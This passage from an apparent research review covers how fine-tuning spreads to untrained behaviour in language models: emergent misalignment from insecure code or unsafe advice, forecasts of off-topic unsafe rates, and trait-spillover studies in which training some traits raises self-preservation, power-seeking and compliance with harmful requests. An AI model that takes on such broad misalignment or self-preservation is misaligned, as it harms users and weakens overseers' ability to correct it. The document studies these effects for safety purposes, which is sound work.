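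The second concerns leading prompts designed to draw out extreme views. A judge scored how extreme the responses were, from 0 to 1. Right-leaning training raised the score on hard-right prompts from 0.09 to 0.28, and on hard-left prompts from 0.11 to 0.31. A conservative speaker should not become more willing to voice hard-left views, so part of the change was probably a general readiness to go along with the question, which the politics of the training data can't explain.

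### Sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to answer the question "What's your favorite sports team?" Terry trained one copy on 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states, and the other on 99 answers naming teams from the American South. Terry predicted in advance that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative, in line with the usual politics of each region.

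The test had nine questions, fixed before the experiment. Each asked for a rating from 0 to 9, for example of support for gay marriage or the immigration agency ICE. For eight of the nine, the original model put more than 95% of its probability on one digit.

The prediction was wrong. Both fine-tuned models changed their answers considerably, but in much the same way, and neither moved clearly left or right. Both supported the right to bear arms more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion. Both often rated ICE at 0, where the original gave 5, and occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, where the original gave 9.

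Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions. The original model tends to say that an AI has no personal views, while all 197 training answers state a preference without hesitation. The examples are therefore strong evidence that the speaker has opinions, and both datasets provide this evidence equally. The models may instead have become confused. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model once replied that marriage equality is a basic human right.

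Bayes' rule makes the failure more surprising. If a fan from anywhere in the country would name one of 300 teams and a Southern fan one of 99, each Southern answer favours a Southern speaker by about 3 to 1, so 99 answers should be enough to identify the speaker as Southern. But the models were asked only about politics, so we can't tell whether they failed to learn the region or learned it without the politics that Terry associated with it. Questions about the speaker's home state or favourite food would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

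Graham and colleagues succeeded with a similar cultural test using music. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers expressing a preference for either country music, chosen to suggest a conservative American, or pop, indie and hip-hop, chosen to suggest a progressive one. On other subjects, the models moved right after training on the country answers and left after training on the others. The two studies differ in model, in how much each answer reveals about the speaker, and in how they measured politics, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

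### Does the account name the axis beforehand?

Most of the evidence for the speaker account consists of explanations given after the results were known. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the persona selection model, one critic argues that the opposite results would have been just as easy to explain. Most people who write insecure code are unskilled, not malicious, so if the insecure-code model had stayed friendly, a supporter could have said that it had correctly inferred a well-meaning but incompetent programmer. The critic asks for surprising predictions written down before the experiment.

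A reply in the same thread defends the theory by arguing that some of the insecure code looks worse than an honest mistake. About a sixth of the examples add, unasked, a command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. The critic disagrees, because programmers often use this command to make errors go away, but concedes that the bird names are harder to explain in the opposite direction, because few people today use those names for fun.

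The formula weakens the critic's argument about how common incompetence is. An unskilled programmer who leaves a hole in 30% of tasks is a third as likely to produce each example as a saboteur who does so in 90%, and over 6,000 examples that gap overwhelms any difference in prior. But a kind programmer who leaves a hole every time fits the examples as well as the saboteur does, so the choice between those two depends on the prior, which neither side of the exchange measured.

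The theory can also explain results that appear to contradict it. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. Ordinary speakers don't do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray an Assistant who is knowledgeable but inclined to say "no" to such questions, and is doing it badly. That may be true, but odd behaviour can't refute the theory if it can always be explained as a bad portrayal.

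*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) predicted in advance that a behaviour learned in one context would spread further if the persona in that context were first made more like the model's default one, and this happened in all nine conditions tested. But that prediction is about how far a behaviour spreads, not which of several confounded features a model will learn. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes another gap: the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be.

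To predict the axis, a researcher would have to estimate the terms of the formula. For the chemist, this could mean prompting the original model to answer as a French person, a Victorian, a chemist and various combinations of these, and recording the probability it assigns to the 300 training answers in each role. The priors are harder to estimate, but they matter only for speakers who fit the answers about equally well. The researcher would publish the ranking, fine-tune the model, and then ask it who governs its country. If models repeatedly learned features of speakers ranked low on the list, that would be evidence against the account. The right speaker could also be missing from the list, much as Graham and colleagues could only detect shifts on subjects they had thought to ask about.

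It would also count against the account if changing the implied speaker but not the answers made no difference, as in Nadaf's comparison of judged answers, or if the effect depended on something unrelated to the speaker. The training method may be such a factor. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) found that training a trait with example answers changed other traits differently from training the same trait with rewards. They say the persona selection model doesn't explain this difference. But the rewarded model learned from its own answers, which may have implied a different speaker from the example answers.

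## How far the learned feature spreads beyond the training topic

A chemist model with short reach has learned the rule "answer as if it were 1850 when the question is about chemistry". This looks like the natural rule to learn, since it doesn't change answers on other topics. Researchers seem to have expected similarly narrow rules. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the first emergent misalignment result was published found that result highly unexpected.

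In the same work, even models with only half a billion parameters became broadly misaligned. So did models trained with the smallest possible version of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

### Why the narrow rule often loses

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and others, 2026) directly compared the general solution with the narrow one. According to a summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability.

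A model with two weights shows what these measures can mean. Its input is a pair of numbers describing the prompt, x₁ and x₂. The first is 3 for every request for advice, because such requests have a lot in common. The second is the topic, 1 for medicine and −1 for cooking. The model's recklessness score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero, and the developer trains the model to score 1 on a medical prompt, (3, 1).

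Each gradient step changes the weights in proportion to the prompt, so the weights stay in the ratio 3:1 and end at (0.3, 0.1). The medical score is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, as intended. On a cooking prompt, (3, −1), the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The model has become nearly as reckless about cooking, although no training example was about cooking.

A narrow solution also exists, with weights of (1/6, 1/2), which give exactly 1 on medicine and 0 on cooking. To get it, the developer has to add a second requirement to the training, for example by including cooking prompts with a target of 0. The narrow solution is less efficient than the general one because it needs a change 1.67 times as large (a weight length of 0.53 compared with 0.32) for the same medical score. It is also less stable, because random errors of, for example, 10% of each solution's length disturb the narrow model's medical score 1.67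 times as much as the general model's.

This result depends on the shared part of the prompt being larger than the topic part. Otherwise, the same training would leave cooking at 0. So the model can sometimes learn the narrow rule, and how far a behaviour spreads should depend on how much the model's representations of the two topics have in common.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different learning-rate schedule would find a narrow solution that the usual way of training misses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raise the rate again, which might move the model from one solution to another. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training error and better behaviour on other topics. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank as they sampled more answers. In most of their experiments,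 misalignment on other topics rose as the training error fell. Changing the schedule did not find a narrow solution, but this doesn't prove that none is within reach, since all the runs may have ended in much the same place.

### Small updates with wide effects

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a model can have broad effects even when its weights move only a little. They study a model fine-tuned on a few examples by gradient descent with squared error, and measure the off-target change, which is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on another set of inputs.

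Their argument has two steps. Fine-tuning has to remove the model's initial errors on the training examples, so the weights must move at least a certain distance. The weights also move almost entirely in the directions that the training examples determine. If every one of those directions also affects the other inputs, the outputs there must change:

off-target change ≥ c × (γ‖r₀‖ / ασ)².

Here ‖r₀‖ is the size of the initial errors, σ is the fastest rate at which moving the weights can change the training outputs, α is a scaling factor that can be set to 1, and c is a constant. The important quantity is γ, the tangent-space overlap. It is the smallest change in the outputs on the other inputs, per unit of weight movement, over all the directions in which the training examples can push the weights.

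The two-weight model has only one such direction, (3, 1). Moving the weights one unit along it changes the cooking score by γ = 8/√10, or about 2.5. The initial error is 1 and σ is √10, so the bracketed term is 0.8. With c = ½, the bound is 0.32, which exactly equals the off-target change in a model whose cooking score moves from 0 to 0.8.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model and on small networks, including one with a single attention layer. They pretrained each on two artificial populations of inputs, A and B, changed the labels of a few examples from A, and fine-tuned on those examples. The outputs on B changed more when the two populations shared more directions. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights substantially reduced that movement, but the outputs on B still changed a lot when the overlap was large.

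They also found that moving B further from A could increase the effect, because they moved B by making its inputs larger. The same happens in the two-weight model, where the prompt (6, −2) is further from the medical prompt than (3, −1) is, but its score changes more, by 1.6 instead of 0.8.

The theorem does not yet explain emergent misalignment. Since γ is the smallest effect over all the directions, adding training examples can only lower it, and the bound weakens as the dataset grows. For a set of 6,000 coding tasks, the bound is probably too weak to be useful. The theorem also covers any change in the outputs, whether or not the trained behaviour appears. Awasthi and colleagues call for a more detailed study on real language models.

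### A line between two rates

Mukherjee and colleagues measured reach in language models directly, by comparing how often a persona appeared inside and outside the training topic. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3, OLMo-3, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Falcon Mamba, which, unlike the others, does not use attention. They trained the unsafe persona on medical advice or extreme sports, and a sycophantic one on legal or medical advice. They also varied the LoRA rank (the size of LoRA's addition to the weights) and changed the learning rate by a factor of a million. For one model, they varied the amount of data and other settings as well.

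The resulting models ranged from almost unchanged to almost always unsafe. But for each pair of topics, the two rates followed approximately one line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here p_in is the rate on the training topic, p_out is the rate on the other topic, and α and β are the line's intercept and slope. Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 98% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 58%.

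Suppose a developer has two fine-tuned models. In this invented example, the first gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 30% of home-repair questions, and the second to 90% and 60%. The probits are 0 and −0.52 for the first model, and 1.28 and 0.25 for the second. The line through these two points has a slope of (0.25 + 0.52) / 1.28, or about 0.61, and an intercept of −0.52. If a third model is unsafe on 98% of medical questions, which has a probit of 2.05, its forecast probit for home repairs is −0.52 + 0.61 × 2.05, or about 0.72, which corresponds to a rate of about 76%. A straight line through the raw percentages would give 66%.

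A simple set of assumptions would produce such a line. Suppose fine-tuning adds a push u towards unsafe answers, and the push needed to make the model answer a medical question unsafely is normally distributed across questions, with standard deviation s. The probit of the unsafe rate is then linear in u. If home-repair questions receive only a fraction k of the push, and the push they need is normally distributed with standard deviation t, the probit of their unsafe rate is also linear in u. Plotting the home-repair probit against the medical probit therefore gives a line with slope ks/t. Longer training raises u and moves the model along this line, but the slope changes only if k, s or t changes.

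Changing settings such as the learning rate mostly moved models along the same line relating unsafe answers on the training topic to unsafe answers on other topics. In the larger Qwen model, changing the LoRA rank or weight decay (which penalises large weights) altered the line's slope by at most 0.13. These are standard ways to restrain what a model learns, but here they reduced unsafe answers on other topics mainly by reducing them on the training topic too.

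### How well the line forecasts

When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models, the line explained at least 90% of the variation in probits for each of the 14 topic pairs in their main comparison. A harder test is to fit the line on four models and forecast the fifth:

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median fit within a single model (1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Median score on a model left out of the fit | 0.67 | 0.94 |
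| Forecasts worse than using the left-out model's own average | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Typical error in the forecast rate | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

The difference between the personas looks less important given the last row, which shows that the errors were about the same size in percentage points. The scores for unsafe advice fall when a model's rates outside the training topic hardly vary. OLMo-3 was the main exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was only 0.16, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. Its score for cooking was −6.81, although the forecasts were off by 14 points, which is fairly typical.

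The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues graded the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs with two judges. Their own judge classified 25.4% as unsafe, while the judge from Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code classified 4.3% as misaligned. The slopes were similar under both, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, so the linear relation doesn't seem to come from one judge. But a developer can't use a line fitted with one judge to interpret rates from another.

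Calibrating the line also requires fine-tuning several models, measuring both rates in each, and repeating the measurement for every new topic of interest. After that, a new model's rate on the training topic is enough for a forecast, but that rate is known only after training.

The forecast covers only how far a learned feature spreads. In the chemist example, a fitted line could convert a measured rate of Victorian answers about chemistry into an expected rate for cooking, but it wouldn't help predict whether the next fine-tuned model will learn the era or the nationality.

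### Training only the last layers

One intervention, training only some of a model's layers, did change the slope. These models process text through a stack of 28 to 64 layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, the slope was generally lower when the trained layers were later in the stack. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten topic pairs, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. In the larger Qwen model, the median slope was 0.28 lower than when every layer was trained.

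Training only the first layers sometimes made the behaviour spread more than ordinary fine-tuning did. When OLMo-3 learned to give unsafe medical advice, its slope for extreme sports was 1.15 after training only the first three layers, 0.82 after training all layers and 0.69 after training only the last three.

A lower slope limits the spread only if the model has learned the behaviour well. From medicine to home repairs, the pooled slopes were 0.63 for the first layers and 0.37 for the last. If both lines have the invented intercept of −0.52, a medical rate of 95% gives forecast home-repair rates of 70% for the first layers and 53% for the last. The two forecasts are equal at a medical rate of 50%, and at 20% the last layers have the higher forecast, 20% against 15%.

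Real intercepts differ, so the researchers also compared pairs of models whose rates on the training topic were within two points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers gave the lower rate outside the training topic 63% of the time, with a median difference of only 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where both models were unsafe at least half the time on the training topic, training the last layers gave the lower rate 94% of the time, with a median difference of 28 points. These 376 comparisons matter more to a developer who needs the model to learn the trained behaviour thoroughly.

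Nobody has explained why depth has this effect. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the representations behind broadly unsafe behaviour sit at particular depths, which training the last layers would miss. They added an "unsafe" direction to the activations of an untuned model, one layer at a time. The middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where adding the direction works best therefore don't explain why training different layers has different effects.

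The effect also appeared with a harmless skill, when the researchers trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. They scored its answers against reference answers, so they needed no judge. Here a developer would want the skill to spread, so training only the last layers would be a disadvantage.

Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as frequent on other topics as on the training topic, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that other topics act like part of the training topic. This may be partly because the prompts share a form. In the published examples, a user gives a first name and then states a mistaken belief, whether the subject is law or medicine. If the model learns to agree with stated beliefs, every such prompt contains the cue, whatever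 its topic. Unsafe answers about withdrawal symptoms and unsafe answers about wiring have less in common.

### Distance from the training prompts

The rate for a whole topic hides differences between prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which prompts will bring out the trained behaviour. They took 822 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept only those that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They ran the original model on these and on the training prompts, and recorded its activations in a middle layer. They defined a test prompt's distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activations and the average for the training prompts. This measure ignores the length of the activation vector, and it was length that made distance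 misleading in Awasthi and colleagues' experiment.

A judge scored each fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers were less harmful on prompts further from the training data, and the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the distant prompts weren't simply harder to answer harmfully.

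That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it uses the layer that worked best for each model and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. For single questions, Zhang and colleagues could explain 20 to 50% of the variation in harmlessness from activations recorded before fine-tuning, and they first had to train their predictor on the scores of other questions. In three of Li and colleagues' four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully. The insecure code dataset showed the pattern without this confound.

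A developer can compute distance before training, without calibration runs, but it only ranks prompts. The developer needs the probit line to forecast a rate, such as 42% of answers about cooking being unsafe.

The three datasets with the open-endedness problem all consist of requests for advice, so Li and colleagues tested whether the format matters. They rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content. One dataset teaches odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Where the user originally asked what music the assistant likes, the code version has the user ask for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the assistant's original answer. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on ordinary questions, on average. The models seem to have partly learned "act this way when writing code", which is another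 narrow rule that fits such data.

The format also affected what happened inside the models. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues computed a "misalignment direction", the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In OLMo-3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%. Developers therefore can't assume that if removing a direction reduces broad misalignment in one case, it will do so in the next.

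Li and colleagues take their results as evidence against the persona account. When they told models to be evil in the system prompt, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the training data, with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69 in four models. A complete switch to an evil character should produce the same pattern, and emergent misalignment doesn't show it. However, the mixture formula lets a persona's weight vary with the prompt, so a persona could still be at work but weaken far from the training data. The results are mainly evidence against the simpler idea that fine-tuning replaces one character with another everywhere.

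### Sensitivity to wording, length and the judge

Distance helps predict how the feature spreads across subjects, but it hardly predicts the effect of wording. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard test questions, 200 times over. Although the questions kept their meaning, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the ending. Distance had correlations of only −0.06 to −0.12 with this variation in three models. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts did better, at 0.53 to 0.75, but it requires a model that has already been fine-tuned. An estimate of the feature's spread based on eight questions in one wording could therefore be far off.

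*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to the training data. The study used narrow fine-tuning to misalign models, as earlier work had, and then tried to reverse the effect. The quick recovery they showed after a few aligned examples was mostly an artefact of response length, which was confounded with alignment in the training data, much as "carbolic" is confounded with the chemist's era. That recovery had looked like evidence about how deep the misalignment went. When the study evened out the lengths but kept the content, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

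Some apparent spread has little to do with the harmful content of the training data. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small Qwen model that showed emergent misalignment by the standard test after fine-tuning on harmless datasets. Reading the answers by hand showed that the test had counted several kinds of response that shouldn't qualify as emergent. Using human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, Zhang and colleagues found that training on the most downvoted answers made a model broadly misaligned. Training on the most upvoted answers to the same questions did too, to a lesser degree. To measure how much of the spread comes from the harmful content, a developer would need to fine-tune a second copy of the model on good answers to the same questions and subtract its misalignment rate from the first copy's.

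## Forecasting how training one trait changes others

Spillover is the change that training one trait causes in another. For example, a chemist model that learns to answer as if it were 1850 may also become more formal, more confident or less concerned about animals. Developers would like to know beforehand whether training a harmless trait will also produce a harmful one.

Hunter and colleagues measured spillover among 24 traits. These include moral dispositions (such as cooperation and spitefulness), claims a model makes about itself (such as being sentient), and habits of thought (such as weighing probabilities against stakes). Each trait had 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers.

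The researchers raised each trait in four ways. They used a system prompt to tell the model to show the trait, put eight examples of it in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 examples, or trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In the GRPO runs, the model wrote several answers to each question, an LLM judge rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, and training made the higher-rated answers more likely.

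The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a much larger model from another developer. The researchers did not try every method on every model (a base model has no system prompt, for instance), so there were ten combinations of model and method, with 24 runs each. Each combination gives a 24-by-24 matrix whose rows are the traits the researchers tried to raise and whose columns are the traits they measured. The off-diagonal entries show the spillover onto other traits.

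The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait hardly changed. Fine-tuning never raised neuroticism. In the two assistant models, it also did not raise agreeableness or care for users and animals, perhaps because those models already scored high on these traits. The fine-tuning results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a developer trains an assistant to be kinder.

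### The spillover score

The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, first discards answers that give no evidence about the trait, then gives each of the others a score s from 0 to 100. The researchers convert the score to log-odds,

L = ln( (s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s) ),

and define the spillover from trait A to trait B as

S(A → B) = (mean L for B after raising A − mean L for B before) / σ_B.

Here σ_B is the standard deviation of L for trait B across answers from the original model and all the versions that the same method produced. A spillover of 1 means trait B moved by one standard deviation. Like the probit, log-odds stretch the ends of the scale. If σ_B is 2 and every answer's score rises from 10 to 30, the spillover is (−0.84 + 2.15) / 2, or about 0.66, while a rise from 50 to 70 gives 0.42.

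In the successful runs, the average effect on other traits was typically about a quarter of the effect on the target trait. Runs that changed the target trait more also tended to change the other traits more.

To score a forecast, the researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the results. With n results, and d as the difference between an item's two ranks, it is

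ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose training moves five traits by 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, and the forecast was 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The true ranks are 1 to 5, and the forecast ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Four ranks are off by one, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect order would score 1, and random orders would average 0.

This forecast scores well even though it underestimates the largest effect by more than half and has the wrong sign for the last trait. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a harmful trait will stay below some limit. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a forecast with ρ = 0.71 puts two randomly chosen results in the right order about 76% of the time, and one with ρ = 0.35 does so about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

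### What predicts fine-tuning spillover

The researchers tried many ways to forecast the effect of fine-tuning on trait A on some other trait B:

| Basis of the forecast | What it requires | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | Training on A elsewhere | 0.71 |
| Examples in the prompt, base model | Eight examples of A | 0.67 |
| System prompt | An instruction to show A | 0.58 |
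| Average effect on B of training other traits | Fine-tunes of the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning on A | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best conditions | The test questions and rubrics | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | A few fine-tunes unrelated to A | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | Published psychology | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | Questions to the model | about 0.24 |
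| Reverse effect, from B to A | Training on B | 0.18 |
| Examples in the prompt, assistant model | Eight examples of A | 0.16 |

The rows don't all cover the same models and runs, so small differences between them mean little. But forecasts based on experiments mostly did better than those based on reasoning, and the best forecasts came from running the same fine-tune on a different model. In the Redwood study, the ranking of text features also changed only moderately from one model to another. Much of what decides the outcome seems to be common to models that learn from the same data.

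Using a system prompt takes much less compute than fine-tuning and still gives a useful forecast. Examples in the prompt are harder to recommend, because they predicted the effects of fine-tuning well in the base model but hardly at all in its assistant version. They failed to raise the target trait in six of 24 cases in the assistant model, compared with two in the base model. Perhaps assistant training makes a model less likely to continue in the character the examples show, though the experiment doesn't test this.

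Side effects also depend on the training method. When fine-tuning and GRPO targeted the same trait in the same model, their side effects correlated at only 0.42, while the side effects of GRPO correlated at 0.63 across models. A developer who has measured the side effects of training on example answers therefore can't assume that rewarding the same trait will have the same ones. This may be partly because example answers also contain whatever else their author put into them, while the judge's reward depends on a single trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

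### Drift

One of the better forecasts in the table doesn't use the trained trait. To predict how training on A changes B, it takes the average change in B across all the runs that trained something else. Hunter and colleagues call this average "drift".

An invented example shows how such a forecast can score well:

| Trained trait | Effect on caring about the user | Effect on claiming sentience |
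|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Risk-taking | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Narcissism | −1.2 | 0.7 |

The drift forecast for narcissism's effect on caring is −0.9, the average of −1.0 and −0.8. The forecasts for the effects of certainty and risk-taking on caring are −1.0 and −1.1. Narcissism damaged caring the most but has the mildest forecast, and the order of all three is reversed. The forecasts for claiming sentience are also in reverse order. The rank correlation over all six effects is still 0.54, because the forecast correctly ranks every effect on caring below every effect on claiming sentience.

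The drift forecast always ranks the runs backwards within one column of one model's matrix, because leaving a run out of an average lowers the average most when that run had the highest value. Its real score of 0.58 comes entirely from differences between the measured traits and between the models. Any other forecaster, including the best one, could get part of its score in the same way if the models drift alike. Subtracting each trait's average change before scoring would show how much a forecaster gains from information about which trait was trained.

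In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on another trait raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. These changes moved the model towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, they correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model's scores and the assistant's. Extreme scores tend to move towards the middle under almost any disturbance, which alone could produce such a correlation, but it was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for each trait's starting level. They suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes some of the character that post-training gave the model.

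As a control, they also trained three copies of each model on datasets built the same way but not meant to bring out any particular trait. The copies of Qwen3.5-9B moved in the same directions as the models trained on specific traits, but less. Claims of sentience and compliance with harmful requests each rose by 0.15, and care for the user fell by 0.34. So a large part of the drift seems to require data that express some strong trait, no matter which one. This fits Terry's suspicion that the sports-team models had learned to express opinions.

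In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers also found a shared component inside an older model, Qwen3-8B-Base. For each of 24 fine-tunes, they measured the average shift in activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed in at least slightly similar directions, and one common direction made up about half the length of each shift. After they removed it, the shifts for traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

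### Harmless traits that raise harmful ones

Some of the side effects in the matrix are worrying. Averaged over the three models, fine-tuning on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Some of the rise in compliance from cooperation training is probably drift, since the average fine-tune makes Qwen3.5-9B more compliant with harmful requests. Cooperation training also lowered agreeableness by 0.52, which is evidence against the explanation that a cooperative model simply goes along with whatever the user wants.

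If these effects were symmetric, developers could find such links by training a model to be spiteful, seeing which harmless traits change, and expecting training on those traits to change spitefulness in turn. For fine-tuning, this forecast scored only 0.18. For example, training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged, at −0.08. The forecast was much better for GRPO, scoring 0.56.

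Drift may explain some of the asymmetry. If nearly every fine-tune makes a model care less about its users, then training on certainty will too, but training on care need not affect certainty. A trait already at the end of the judge's scale can move in only one direction, which could also cause asymmetry, so the researchers excluded cases where such a trait showed almost no reverse effect.

### Three clusters of traits

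The matrix has some structure apart from drift. Hunter and colleagues treated the altered versions of each model (73 to 89 per model) like people who had taken a personality test, after subtracting the average spillover for each training method. They then applied factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores, to the 19 traits closest to human personality. Three dimensions accounted for about half the variance:

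| Cluster | Traits that rise together | Traits that tend to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism, claims of superintelligence or sentience, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy, acquiring resources | |
| Care | Agreeableness, care for users and animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Principle | Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | |

The cluster names are shorthand for the traits in them. The same three clusters appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, compared with shuffled data that rarely exceeded 0.58. Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics did not clearly belong to any cluster. The number of clusters is less certain than the match between models suggests, because a standard test supported four dimensions for Nemotron, and only one or two when the researchers used just the runs that fine-tuned the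 model to increase a trait.

Sycophancy clusters with power-seeking rather than with care for the user, and cooperation clusters with honesty rather than with agreeableness. A developer going by the everyday meanings of these words would probably have grouped them differently.

### Forecasts from theory

Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts without seeing any results. It could read the test questions and the judge's rubrics, and in most conditions it also received a written hypothesis about how spillover works. One hypothesis came from the persona selection model, and another was that traits pass invisibly from the model that wrote the data to the model trained on it. The forecasts scored between 0.21 and 0.35, and no hypothesis did better than a prompt telling Claude to use any method it liked. Three runs with that open-ended prompt ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, so most of the differences between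 hypotheses could be noise.

The human-personality forecast had a clearer pattern of successes and failures. The researchers matched each trait to its closest human counterpart and assumed that traits that go together in people would also go together in models. The forecast scored 0.41 on the pairs of traits most strongly correlated in people. It predicted effects on narcissism and power-seeking fairly well, but did slightly worse than chance for effects on self-preservation, which has no close counterpart in human personality research. Among the trained traits, it did worst on cooperation, with a correlation of −0.44. Training a model to be certain lowered its agreeableness by 2.2, one of the largest effects, but the human data implied almost no change.

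The models were not very good at predicting how fine-tuning would change them. The researchers asked each one whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another, and in one version they showed it five of the training examples. The models gave the right direction 60% of the time, and Claude did so 64% of the time in its best condition.

Before publishing the results, the group invited outsiders to compete to predict them. Entrants could fill in a matrix or write down a theory, which Claude turned into numbers. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, by megasilverfist (2026), one of the organisers, compares 16 entries, including the group's own hypotheses. Each entry's score is the average of two rank correlations, one for training traits up and one for training them down. The highest achievable score seemed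 to be 0.85.

The winner depends on how the scoring treats blank cells. An entry called Quine left 672 of the grid's 1,152 cells (2 × 24 × 24) blank. The organisers' program ignored blanks, which put Quine first with 0.36. megasilverfist had intended a blank to mean a forecast of no change, and under that rule Quine scores 0.28 and comes fifth, while the human-personality hypothesis leads with 0.30. The second rule is fairer for comparing a partial matrix with a full one, because ignoring blanks lets an entrant skip the hard cells. Even at 0.36, Quine's lead over the best of the group's hypotheses was within the margin of error.

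The simplicity-bias hypothesis scored 0.19, tied for last. Under this hypothesis, Claude had to predict spillover wherever another test rewards the simplest feature of the training data, such as tone, format or particular words. The score was still better than chance. It is also weak evidence against simplicity bias itself, because Claude had to guess which features would be simplest for a model.

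### Confounds inside the trait data

Spillover from cooperation to punitiveness could mean that the model links the two traits, or that the cooperative example answers were also a little punitive, so the model learned both traits from the data. The researchers tried to prevent the second case by scoring every example answer on all the other traits and rewriting questions that caused problems. But they removed a question only when its answers differed strongly on more than one unintended trait, so questions whose answers differed strongly on just one could remain. They acknowledge that natural answers never show one trait cleanly, and that they can't fully separate the effects of the data from those of the model.

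Another confound is that one model wrote most of the answers. In a side experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from three other models, without asking those models to show any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. The correlation for Nemotron was only 0.38, which was no better than chance.

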